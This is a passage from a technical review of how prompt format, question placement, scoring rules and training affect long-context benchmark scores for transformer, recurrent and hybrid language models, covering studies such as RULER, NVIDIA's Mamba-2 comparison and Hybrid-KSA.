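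The words that open a model's answer in the prompt can favour transformers. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment, an opening that repeated the exact words preceding the answer in the context helped the transformer on the multi-key 2 task but not the recurrent models. Chat templates have no direct link to architecture, but if a chat transformer is compared with a recurrent base model, the difference in their scores also reflects their training.

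Two models with the same architecture and size can score very differently if only one was trained for chat. At 4K tokens, the chat version of Llama 2 7B beat the base version by 6 points on RULER's needle tasks (96.9 to 90.9) and by 31 on variable tracking (89.7 to 58.8). LWM's chat version was also slightly better than its base version at variable tracking at 4K, but at 128K it scored 15.2 and the base version scored 66.1.

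One way to accommodate base models is to turn each question into an unfinished statement. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, had Llama 3 70B rewrite questions this way for a test of transformers and recurrent models. "Which team scored the final TD of the game?" became "The team that scored the final TD of the game is". All the models, whatever their architecture, got the same statements, but the format may still have been easier for some than for others.

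### When a model copies the worked example

Worked examples are another common aid for base models, but on a long input the model may copy the example instead of answering. RULER puts a worked example at the start of its prompts for variable tracking and common-word extraction. Hsieh and colleagues found that over 80% of Yi-34B's output in common-word extraction at 128K was a string copied from the example, although the model did not copy at all on short inputs.

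The example probably encourages copying because the same wording comes just before its answer and the real one. A model that continues text by finding an earlier passage with the same words will repeat the example's list, which is wrong here, and can do so without counting anything in the 128K tokens between.

Removing the example did not help, because Yi copied the beginning of the input instead. The team suspects attention sinks, transformers' tendency to give the first few tokens a lot of attention weight whatever they contain. If so, the example gave the model something to copy that looked like an answer, but did not cause the copying.

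LWM and LongAlpaca also copied from the example, and Mixtral copied less. All of these models are transformers. A recurrent model might copy less because it would have to keep the example in its state through the whole input, but it might also lose what the example was meant to show. The RULER study does not report how often Mamba or RWKV copied, so it is unclear which architecture this part of the prompt favours.

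### Question before or after the document

A recurrent model that reads the question first can keep the matching fact and ignore the rest, but if the question comes last, it has to store every fact that might be needed. Arora and colleagues formalize this using set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two lists share an element. Suppose the lists are (7, 11, 1, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9) and (8, 1, 5, 6). Before it can start comparing, a model must remember eight numbers if it reads the longer list first, but only four if it reads the shorter list first. Looking up facts is essentially the same problem, with the facts as one list and the questions as the other.

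If the lists have $|A|$ and $|B|$ elements and the order is not under the model's control, the state must be able to grow with the longer list. The team proved that if the model reads the whole input $p$ times, the lower limit on its state falls to the order of

$$\frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{p}$$

bits. They also showed that a variant of Based, their linear-attention design, can solve the problem after two readings with a state that grows only with the shorter list. The limit concerns what a state could hold, so it does not guarantee that a trained model will use its second reading well.

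In experiments, small Based models did better when the shorter of two lists came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states. A version that could read in both directions was much less sensitive to the order.

Putting the question first can lower a transformer's score. *LongReason* (2025), a benchmark that surrounds short reasoning problems with long background text, tested the question at the beginning and at the end of inputs from 8K to 128K tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well with the question at the end but poorly with it at the beginning. GPT-4o did about equally well with either order on shorter inputs, but its score fell significantly on long inputs when the question came first, possibly because the model has to find the question again across a long text before it can answer.

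The order of the question and the document could favour either recurrent models or transformers. SCROLLS puts a QASPER question before the paper and ZeroSCROLLS puts it after, so recurrent models would probably compare better with transformers on SCROLLS than on ZeroSCROLLS. To test this properly, researchers would need to run matched models on the same questions in both orders.

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) gave models ten documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position from first to last. With the question at the end, a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when the answer was in the first document than when it was in the middle. Two state-space models of similar size, trained on the same text, had no such advantage (−0.1 and −1.8 points).

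Changing the prompt moved these figures as much as changing the architecture did. The table shows results for 200 questions.

| Model and change | Advantage of the first document | Advantage of the last document |
|---|---|---|
| State-space, question after the documents | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| State-space, question before them | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| State-space, question before and after | 10.3 | not given |
| Transformer, usual template | 7.0 | not given |
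| Transformer, alternative template | 0.5 | not given |

The state-space model relied less on the last document when the question came first, as the memory argument predicts. But with 200 questions, differences of a few points could be chance. Behera and colleagues report these differences between positions but not the overall accuracy for each order, so the test does not show whether question-first prompts narrow the gap between the architectures.

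### Reading the document twice

When the question follows the document, repeating both can improve a recurrent model's score. Arora and colleagues included the document and question twice before asking for the answer, so the question came before the second copy of the document. Across 16 recurrent models and six datasets, this raised the average score by 11 points without any training.

The transformers improved almost as much. The table compares three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. "Longer documents" are FDA, SWDE and Natural Questions, cut to about 1,000 tokens that still include the answer. "Short passages" are SQuAD, TriviaQA and DROP, whose passages average between 150 and 310 tokens. DROP questions often need counting or arithmetic.

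| Model | Longer documents, once | Longer documents, twice | Short passages, once | Short passages, twice | All six, once | All six, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.8 | 63.9 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 42.2 | 52.5 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 33.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 46.5 |

On short passages, the transformer gained 11.9 points and Mamba 12.4. On longer documents, they gained 8.1 and 11.2. Limited memory might account for Mamba's extra 3 points on longer documents, but it cannot account for the rest of the gain, because the transformer also improved despite having the whole passage in its cache from the start. In versions trained on only 10 billion tokens, the gap did not widen with length, and Mamba gained about 4 points more than the transformer on both kinds of text.

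Based scored 51.8 with two readings, higher than the transformer's 47.8 with one. This is useful to someone choosing a system, but the transformer still scored higher when the models had the same number of readings. It led Based by 7.5 points and Mamba by 13.1 with one reading, and by 6 and 11.3 with two.

Repeating the prompt can help transformers because they read from left to right. A document's tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, but when the prompt is repeated, the document's tokens in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives this explanation and reports tests of repetition on versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Repeating the whole prompt improved the results in 47 of 70 tests and made none worse.

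Repeating the prompt may also help a base model infer what kind of reply is expected. On SQuAD, the largest Mamba model's share of irrelevant replies fell from 51.3% to 13.8% with the repeated prompt, but errors in which it repeated itself rose from 5.5% to 32.9%.

A second copy adds less computation for a recurrent model than for a transformer, because doubling the input doubles the recurrent model's computation but quadruples the number of comparisons in attention. In a speed test at 32,768 tokens, Based's linear attention took 9.0 milliseconds for a doubled input, while an optimised implementation of ordinary attention took 107.8 milliseconds for a single copy. But the doubled input must still fit within the length the model can handle. The models above had a training length of 2K tokens, which is why the documents had to be so short. Two copies of an average QASPER paper come to nearly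 10,000 tokens.

The team also built the second reading into an architecture called JRT-RNN, which processes the first 1,024 tokens in both directions so that information from the question is available while it processes the document. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 49.5, against 42.6 for Based and 51.4 for the transformer. Some of those tests also repeated short inputs to fill the 1,024 tokens, which helped. Even with much of the order problem removed, a large gap remained on FDA documents of 2,000 tokens, where JRT-RNN scored 55.2 and the transformer 79.7.

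### Scoring rules

Exact match is stricter than answer F1 or RULER's rule, because the whole reply has to equal the reference. If the question is when an observatory opened and the reference is "1911", the reply "It opened in 1911" is marked wrong.

| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Reference appears in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The observatory opened in 1911. | 0 | 40 | 100 |
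| When did the observatory close? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mellum 2 gave the last kind of reply, which no scoring rule would count as correct. The second kind of reply is a problem only under the stricter rules. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) asked models to return a single fact from a Wikipedia page placed among irrelevant ones. Some models left out other words more consistently than others, so the paper counts any answer that contains the fact as correct.

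As on QASPER, a strict scoring rule can make a difference in answer length look like a difference between architectures. Arora and colleagues used the lenient rule for every model and stopped each reply at a line break or after 48 tokens. Their results therefore do not show whether exact match or F1 would widen the gap between Mamba and the transformer.

### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can make other features of the prompt format matter less. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 with the default prompt. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* found little or no gain from repeating the prompt when models reasoned, and notes that reasoning models often learn to repeat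 parts of the request themselves.

Reasoning should help a transformer more than a recurrent model. A transformer that restates the question after reading can look up the evidence again, while a recurrent model can't recover a fact that its state no longer holds without a second copy of the document. Reasoning could still help a recurrent model combine facts it has kept. Neither study compared the two architectures, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

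Reasoning can also prevent a model from answering at all. Kojic and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B, a transformer, and Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid, sometimes reasoned without end, which leads to scores near zero. The fault is therefore not specific to one architecture. The team suspects that the smallest models in these families had too little reinforcement learning on their own output. They cut off the reasoning of every such model after 32,000 tokens, a limit they call arbitrary. A much lower limit would have penalised whichever model reasons longest, even if it had read the text correctly.

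## What did NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison find?

In NVIDIA's comparison, a pure Mamba-2 model matched a transformer on short tasks but was much worse at looking up facts in its input. A hybrid with only four attention layers closed nearly all of that gap. The measured differences depend heavily on the test. The three models score almost the same on QASPER, but the best and worst are 30 points apart on RULER. On HotpotQA, the transformer beats the hybrid in one benchmark and loses to it in another.

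### The models and their training

Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with between 8.2 and 8.7 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The data was about 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code. All three models used the same tokenizer, batch size and learning rates, and trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. An earlier round on 1.1 trillion tokens included the original Mamba, which the team dropped because it took almost three times as long to train as Mamba-2.

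The team chose the hybrid's mix of layers by testing models with 130 million parameters. Prediction error was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention, so the large hybrid got 4 attention layers out of 56. A model can have low average prediction error and still recall poorly, so 8% may not be the best share for long documents.

The transformer and the hybrid differ in more than their share of attention layers. The transformer uses RoPE, while the hybrid has no position encoding and doesn't need it, because its first layer is a Mamba-2 layer, which processes tokens in order. They also use different activation and normalisation functions, and the team searched for a good layout for the hybrid but gave the transformer a standard one. The team trained only one model of each kind on the full data, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

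The team extended the transformer and the hybrid to longer inputs by training each on another 50 billion tokens, in one version with 16K-token inputs and in another with 32K. They filled each input with unrelated shorter texts rather than selecting long documents, so training gave the models little practice at connecting distant passages. They did not extend Mamba-2, so its results are for the 4K model only.

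### QASPER and RULER at 4K

The table compares the three models before the extension. The last two columns give separate RULER averages for the five tasks with several needles (the three multi-key tasks, multi-value and multi-query) and for the other eight tasks.

| Model | QASPER | RULER, all 13 tasks | Five tasks with several needles | Other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 25.7 | 52.1 | 28.7 | 66.8 |
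| Transformer | 28.5 | 77.6 | 88.6 | 70.7 |
| Hybrid | 28.8 | 82.0 | 95.3 | 73.7 |

Mamba-2 trailed the transformer by 25.5 points on RULER, and five tasks accounted for 90% of that gap. On the other eight, the gap averaged 4 points. Mamba-2 beat the transformer 83 to 75 at finding a single identifier in essays, and the two were level on frequent-word extraction. Mamba-2's worst results were on multi-key 2 and 3, where the whole text consists of needles. It scored 13.8 and 5.5 on those tasks, against the transformer's 94 and 58.

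One would expect roughly this pattern from a fixed-size state, but a lack of space can't fully explain it. Multi-key 1 has just four needles, and Mamba-2 scored 40 on it while the transformer scored 99.5. Four seven-digit numbers need very little of a state that holds 58.7 million numbers. Mamba-2 seems to have trouble distinguishing similar facts, even when there are only a few.

On QASPER, Mamba-2 is only 2.8 points behind. One reason is that a difference in recall can change the score only a little. In tests by Dasigi and colleagues, LED scored only about 10 points higher overall with the paper than without it, and 8 points higher on abstractive answers. A model that reads the paper but recalls it imperfectly should lose only some of those points. NVIDIA's scores probably cover only abstractive answers, because the team used the LM Evaluation Harness and scored generated text. Newer models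 can gain more from the paper, but the NVIDIA team did not test its own models without it.

Truncation probably narrowed the gap too. The average QASPER input is longer than the models' training length. Waleffe and colleagues do not say how they handled longer inputs, but their 4K transformer scored 23.4 on NarrativeQA, whose inputs average 86,000 tokens. A transformer normally fails completely that far beyond its training length, so the software must have truncated the text. If it also truncated long research papers, none of the three models processed more than about 4,000 tokens at a time. The 16K versions could process nearly every paper whole, yet the transformer's QASPER score rose by only 1.2 points and the hybrid's by 2.2.

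The gap on QASPER was unusually small for a test on real documents. On MultiFieldQA, a LongBench dataset that also asks about single documents and uses F1, Mamba-2 scored 29.3, the transformer 38.4 and the hybrid 39.0. Bai and colleagues asked the dataset's writers to choose questions with answers as definite as possible, so a correct reply is more likely to match the reference than on QASPER. Across all nine natural long-context tasks in the study, Mamba-2 averaged 34.3, and the other two models averaged 40.7 and 40.8. The QASPER result alone is weak evidence that Mamba-2 answers questions about long papers nearly as well as a transformer.

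### The phone book in both orders

The phone-book test comes from Jelassi and colleagues, who gave pretrained models a list of random names and numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, their smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion).

Waleffe and colleagues repeated the test at 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained the phone book, two example questions with answers, and the real question. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens of input, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 1,000. These figures are rough because each is an average over only 20 random phone books. A model with a true accuracy of 86% would still get all 20 right about one time in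 twenty.

Mamba-2's wrong answers often had many of the correct digits in the right place, which the team calls "fuzzy memory". Interference between stored values could produce such near misses, since the state would still hold some information about each entry. The test gives no credit for them, so a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none right.

In the reversed version, the person's name appears before the phone book and the request for the number comes after it, so a recurrent model needs to store only one number. Both Mamba models did better on this version, but their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

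This is surprising, because the small recurrent models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on a lookup task had no trouble with long inputs when the key came first. The difference is probably that those models were trained on this exact task, while NVIDIA's were trained mostly on ordinary text, which seldom states in advance what the reader will have to remember. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on phone books would help, but they did not try it. They also ran the reversed version only on the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. More training might have helped there, as it did in the standard order.

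The hybrid had none of these problems in the standard order. Its 4K version was perfect up to 5,500 tokens, and its 16K and 32K versions also stayed perfect somewhat beyond their training lengths. The extended transformers started to make mistakes as the phone book approached their training lengths. A version of the hybrid trained on 128K-token inputs could find a number in a list of more than 150,000 tokens. Four attention layers with a complete cache were therefore enough for exact lookup over a very long input, at least when the question repeats the name exactly as it appears in the list.

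### Three formats for the same multiple-choice questions

Mamba-2 also did badly on a test with short inputs. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, usually treated as a test of knowledge. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Peru and offers Quito, Lima, Bogotá and La Paz. There are at least three ways to get an answer from a language model:

- In the standard format, the prompt lists the options with the letters A to D, and the program checks which letter the model considers most likely.
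- In the second format, the prompt lists the options in the same way, but the program compares the probabilities of the full answers, such as "Lima".
- In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program again compares the probabilities of the full answers.

The table shows accuracy for the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, with five worked examples in the prompt. Guessing gives 25%.

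| Model | Letters | Full answers, options listed | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 46.6 | 39.2 |
| Mamba | 28.0 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 38.2 |

When the models had to answer with the letter of a listed option, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer and barely above chance. In the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options, Mamba-2 was 1 point behind and Mamba matched the transformer. Listing the options raised the transformer's score by about 7 points and lowered both Mamba models' scores by 8 to 10. Waleffe and colleagues conclude that the models contain about the same amount of knowledge, but that the recurrent ones have trouble linking it to an option listed earlier in the prompt.

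Later work supports this reading. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) cut Llama 3.1 8B down to about 4 billion parameters, and it still scored 66% on MMLU. When they switched off one attention head, the score fell to about 25%, while the average on six tests that need knowledge but little lookup stayed at 39%. The head was one of a pair in which one head gathers the content of each option at the option's last token and the other uses these summaries to pick the right option. Recurrent models develop the same mechanism, but it works less well because they shift less sharply from one token to the next. In the hybrids that Bick and colleagues examined, the attention layers took over the second step.

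More training nearly closed the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer on MMLU. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7, the transformer 50.1 and the hybrid 53.6 when answering by letter with five examples in the prompt. Without examples, Mamba-2 scored slightly higher than the transformer. The hybrid had trailed the transformer until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a study that stopped earlier would have ranked the transformer above it. The phone-book problem, however, remained at the end of training.

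The letter format matters for tests on long documents because LongBench v2 also has four options per question. A recurrent model could find the right passage and still choose the wrong letter because it fails to match its answer to an option.

### How much of the hybrid's lead comes from one task

After the extension, the hybrid scored 74.2 on RULER at 16K and 69.9 at 32K, compared with 62.3 and 56.5 for the transformer. A large part of this lead comes from variable tracking. The prompt for that task includes a worked example, and the transformer's replies showed that it tended to copy the example's answer, as Yi and LWM had done in the original RULER study.

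| RULER task | Transformer, 4K | Hybrid, 4K | Transformer, 32K | Hybrid, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking | 79.2 | 90.6 | 0.35 | 79.9 |
| Multi-key 3 (identifiers only) | 58.0 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 81.5 |
| Single 3 (identifier in essays) | 75.3 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 96.8 |
| Frequent-word extraction | 76.3 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 36.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 77.6 | 82.0 | 56.5 | 69.9 |
| Average without variable tracking | 77.5 | 81.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 |

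At 32K, the hybrid's lead over all 13 tasks adds up to 174.65 points, or 13.4 per task. Variable tracking contributes 79.55 of them. Without it, the average lead is

$$\frac{174.65-79.55}{12}\approx 7.9$$

One of the 13 tasks thus accounts for 46% of the total. At 16K it accounts for 49%, and leaving it out reduces the lead from 11.9 points to 6.5.

Copying is a fault, and someone who needs a model to follow such prompts has good reason to count it against the transformer. But it is weak evidence of whether the transformer can trace a chain of variables, which it did fairly well at 4K. Running the task without the worked example might have shown how much of that ability remained after the extension.

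Most of the hybrid's remaining lead comes from the two tasks in which the model must return a long identifier. Memory size can't explain this, since the transformer keeps the whole input in its cache. Context extension can't be the cause either, because the hybrid was already far ahead on both tasks at 4K, before any extension. The hybrid was a better model in many ways, and it also beat the transformer on all twelve of the study's short tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

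The transformer's score of 56.5 at 32K is also low for a model of its kind. Hsieh and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer of about the same size, scored 87.4 at that length. Llama had different data and much more training on long inputs. The low score therefore reflects NVIDIA's brief training on long inputs more than any limit of transformers, and a hybrid's lead over this transformer may not hold against better-trained ones.

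One exception to the hybrid's lead was frequent-word extraction, where it trailed the transformer by 11 points at 4K and 17 at 32K. This is odd, because a recurrent state should be well suited to keeping running totals, and the pure Mamba-2 model matched the transformer at 4K. Waleffe and colleagues do not explain the result.

### HotpotQA with two different winners

Both LongBench and RULER include questions from HotpotQA, but the same two models rank differently in the two versions.

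| Version of the models | LongBench, transformer | LongBench, hybrid | RULER, transformer | RULER, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 36.3 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| 16K | 48.6 | 42.2 | 37.3 | 44.0 |
| 32K | 48.2 | 41.9 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

(LongBench uses the same inputs for every model, with an average of 13,300 tokens, so a longer training length helps. RULER's inputs grow with the training length, so its scores fall.)

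At 16K, the transformer leads by 6.4 points in LongBench and trails by 6.8 in RULER, a difference of 13.2 points between the two results. LongBench has 200 of these questions, and the team used 400 for RULER. Even under pessimistic assumptions, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents cause the problem by disturbing the state of the hybrid's Mamba-2 layers before the question, which comes last. The extension training could have made this worse. It packed unrelated texts into one input without separating them in the state, so the Mamba-2 layers may have learned to treat neighbouring documents as connected. To explain why this would hurt in only one benchmark, the team points to the source of the added text, which they describe as random Wikipedia passages in LongBench and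 random HotpotQA paragraphs in RULER.

They did not test this hypothesis, and it doesn't fit well with how the benchmarks are built. According to Bai and colleagues, LongBench's added passages are the full Wikipedia articles behind the distractors that HotpotQA supplies. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) describes those distractors as eight curated paragraphs per question. RULER instead adds paragraphs drawn at random from the whole dataset, most of which have nothing to do with the question. Paragraphs are also shorter than articles, so a RULER input changes subject more often than a LongBench input of the same length. If unrelated neighbouring passages confused the hybrid, it should have done worse on RULER.

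A more plausible version is that the hybrid has trouble with text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. LongBench has more of such text. The needle tasks seem to count against this, since on multi-key 2 at 16K, where the text is made entirely of distractors, the hybrid scored 92 and the transformer 57. But needle questions need only an exact match, and the hybrid could be good at that and weaker at matching by meaning.

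The scoring rules also differ. Extra words lower the F1 score in LongBench but don't affect the RULER score, so a hybrid that wrote slightly longer answers than the transformer would produce this kind of reversal. The team did not report answer lengths. The hybrid did beat the transformer on QASPER and TriviaQA, which also use F1, so it can't be writing much longer answers in general. Scoring the same HotpotQA replies under both rules would show how much of the reversal comes from the scoring.

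Which model looks better on natural documents also depends on the choice of tasks. At 32K, the transformer averaged 45.6 on the nine natural tasks and the hybrid 44.2. The transformer's lead comes from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. On the other six tasks, the hybrid averaged 50.9 and the transformer 50.3.

### The hybrid's sensitivity to prompts

MuSiQue questions chain together two to four simpler ones. When Waleffe and colleagues made small changes to the prompt, the 4K hybrid's score on this dataset varied more than twice as much as the transformer's. The hybrid scored between 10.6 and 16.2, and the transformer between 15.3 and 17.7.

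In the study's main results, the hybrid scored 15.2 and the transformer 17.7. The transformer's score is its highest with any of the prompts tested, while the hybrid's is almost a point below its best. Using the best prompt for each model would shrink the gap from 2.4 points to 1.5, and using the worst for each would widen it to 4.6. The hybrid with its best prompt also beat the transformer with its worst, so a careless choice of prompts could have reversed the ranking.

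The team adds that LongBench's prompts were optimised for transformers. That could explain part of the hybrid's deficit on HotpotQA, where it trailed by 6.4 points and prompt wording alone produced a spread of 5.5 points. However, the team reports ranges for only one dataset and does not say how many prompts it tried. With 200 questions, some of the difference between the two ranges could also be due to chance.

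## What have later comparisons on equal training data found?

In later comparisons on equal or nearly equal training data, hybrids mostly match or beat transformers on RULER, while pure recurrent models still do worse on recall. The hybrids' leads are largest on the longest inputs, but weak baselines or differences in how the models encode positions probably explain part of those leads. Models with higher RULER scores have improved little on questions about real papers, at least among small models.

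### How many attention layers recall needs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to find out which linear layers work best in a hybrid and how many attention layers they need. They trained half of the models at 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and the other half at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, all with a context window of 4,096 tokens. The small models recalled so little that the team reports RULER scores only for the large ones.

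The table includes two designs not discussed above. GLA is linear attention with a separate decay gate for each entry of the key. HGRN-2 also has such gates, and it adds new information more strongly wherever it decays the old information more.

| Linear layers per attention layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 32.0 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
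| 24 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 39.5 |

The transformer's published average is 42.3. Four of the hybrids beat it, and the best pure linear model is 7 points behind. However, the transformer's published task scores average only 39.0 under the weighting that reproduces the hybrids' averages. If 39.0 is right, six hybrids beat the transformer, and the best pure linear model is 3 points behind.

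Recall generally improves with more attention layers, but not smoothly. DeltaNet's score fell by 6.5 points when its share of attention layers roughly doubled, from one per 24 linear layers to one per 12. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise. The type of linear layer also matters, since GLA with a quarter of its layers as attention scored lower than Gated DeltaNet with none. A linear model that scores well without attention does not always make the best hybrid, since HGRN-2 rose from 20.3 alone to 43.4 with some attention layers.

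None of this shows up on short tasks, where the averages for the different ratios all lie between 47.2 and 48.0.

The transformer itself did poorly on the single-needle tasks, scoring 55.9, while the best hybrid from each of the four families scored between 66.0 and 87.5. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 90.9 on all eight needle tasks at 4K, so Wang and colleagues' transformer had probably not finished learning to retrieve. However, it scored highest on RULER's two question-answering tasks, with 41.2 against 39.1 for the best hybrid.

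### Mixing between layers or within them

Most hybrids alternate whole layers of attention and recurrence. Others put both in the same layer, with some heads using attention and others a recurrent state. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at about 1 billion parameters, with Mamba-2 as the recurrent part and a training length of 8K tokens.

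When each model was trained on 60 billion tokens, both kinds of hybrid had lower prediction error than the transformer and the pure Mamba-2 model. Hybrids that combine attention and Mamba-2 within layers did slightly better than those that alternate layers of each. Among the alternating hybrids, equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers gave the lowest error, but one attention layer for every five Mamba-2 layers was nearly as good and ran faster. Attention worked best in the middle layers, and placing it in the first layer made a hybrid worse than either pure design.

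The team then hid a seven-digit number in texts of up to 14K tokens. The transformer failed almost completely beyond 8K, and Mamba-2 had trouble retrieving the number when it was far back in the text. Both hybrids still retrieved it well at about 12K, one and a half times their training length. The models in this test had equal computing budgets rather than equal data, so the hybrids and Mamba-2 had trained on 72 to 73 billion tokens and the transformer on 60 billion. A fifth more data is unlikely to explain why the transformer began to fail exactly at its training length.

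The same models, fine-tuned on real documents, give a less one-sided picture. GovReport asks for summaries of long government reports.

| Model | GovReport | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.6 | 54.7 | 51.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.1 | 55.6 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, mixed between layers | 19.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, mixed within layers | 20.8 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

Mamba-2 did about as well as the transformer on SQuAD's short paragraphs but scored 15 points lower on TriviaQA and 7 points lower on the summaries. The hybrids closed nearly all of that gap but did not clearly outperform the transformer.

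### Which layers do the retrieving

Qiao and colleagues studied where long-range information comes from in hybrid models. Their hybrids alternate attention layers with one of six other layer types. Three of these are recurrent, and three use sliding windows, in which a token attends only to the most recent tokens. The models they examined have about 0.2 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 100 billion tokens, with a training length of 16K.

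When the team limited the attention layers to about the last 2,000 tokens, predictions that depend on distant text got much worse, but the same limit on the recurrent layers changed little. In a second experiment, the team hid one of eight possible numbers in a 16K text and trained a simple classifier to recognise it from the model's internal values after each layer. In the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, a single attention layer raised the classifier's accuracy from 27% to 74%, while the recurrent layers around it added almost nothing to the accuracy.

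In these hybrid models, the attention layers do nearly all the long-range retrieval, and the other layers mainly affect how soon the attention layers learn it. A hybrid with 2,048-token windows learned retrieval later than one with 128-token windows. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this is because a large window already contains most of what helps to predict the next word, so the attention layers can improve the prediction only slightly by using earlier text.

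This may also explain why Qiao and colleagues' results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who found that hybrids with RetNet, a linear layer that fades old content at a fixed rate, retrieved almost nothing. Qiao and colleagues' hybrid with Lightning Attention, which fades content in the same way, ended up close to their other hybrids. Their longest runs used 1,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 77 for Wang and colleagues' large models. Part of the apparent difference in quality between linear layers could therefore come from how quickly the attention layers beside them learn.

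### The Hybrid-KSA results at 128K

The OneRec team at the video company Kuaishou reported one of the largest leads over full attention. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) introduces an attention layer, KSA, that adds a summary token after every eight tokens of text. Each token attends directly to roughly the last 1,000 tokens and to older text only through the summaries. The cache still grows, at an eighth of the usual rate, so KSA is not recurrent. Hybrid-KSA has three KSA layers for each ordinary attention layer, and the team built other hybrids with the same ratio for comparison.

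The team trained models of 1.9 billion parameters from scratch on 400 billion tokens, first at a context length of 8K and finally at 128K. In a second experiment, it replaced most of the attention layers in Qwen3-4B, a trained transformer, and continued training for 85 billion tokens. The table gives average RULER scores.

| Model | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: full attention | 76.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 48.8 |
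| From scratch: Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 79.8 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 59.9 |
| From scratch: Hybrid-KSA | 80.7 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Continued: full attention | 92.9 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 65.9 |
| Continued: linear-attention hybrid | 86.4 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| Continued: Hybrid-KSA | 93.0 | 88.9 | 76.0 | 71.7 |

Among models trained from scratch, Hybrid-KSA leads full attention by 16.6 points at 128K but by less than 5 at the other lengths shown. Full attention can represent anything that KSA can look up in its summaries, so the full-attention model's sudden drop after 64K probably comes from training.

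There are other signs that this baseline is weak. It had the highest final training loss of the four designs with reported figures, 1.572 against 1.534 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 1.524 for Hybrid-KSA. It also scored 23.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the two hybrids scored 33.3 and 36.9. Those problems are short, so memory for long inputs can't explain the gap. Hybrids may learn more from the same data, as Bae and colleagues' results also suggest, or the training settings, which were the same for all the designs, may have suited the transformer badly.

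The low learning rate used for context extension may have put the transformer at a disadvantage. After the 8K stage, the team greatly slowed RoPE's rotations to prepare for longer inputs and cut the maximum learning rate to a fortieth of its previous value. The transformer had to adjust the attention in all 24 layers to the new rotations, while the Gated DeltaNet hybrid had to do so in only 6. With such small updates, the transformer may not have finished adjusting. Extending it again at a higher learning rate would test this.

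The follow-up, *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), trained the 1.9-billion-parameter Hybrid-KSA on up to 51.3 billion additional tokens at a high learning rate, but the model's mean RULER score never rose above its original 72.6. More training therefore does not always improve RULER scores, though this result does not show whether it would improve the transformer's.

The second experiment has a stronger baseline. It averages 83.7 over six lengths, between the 73.9 and 86.7 that Tang and colleagues got from the 1.7B and 8B versions of Qwen3 with Jet-Long. The linear-attention hybrid trails this baseline by 5 to 11 points at every length up to 64K and leads only at 128K, by 2.1 points.

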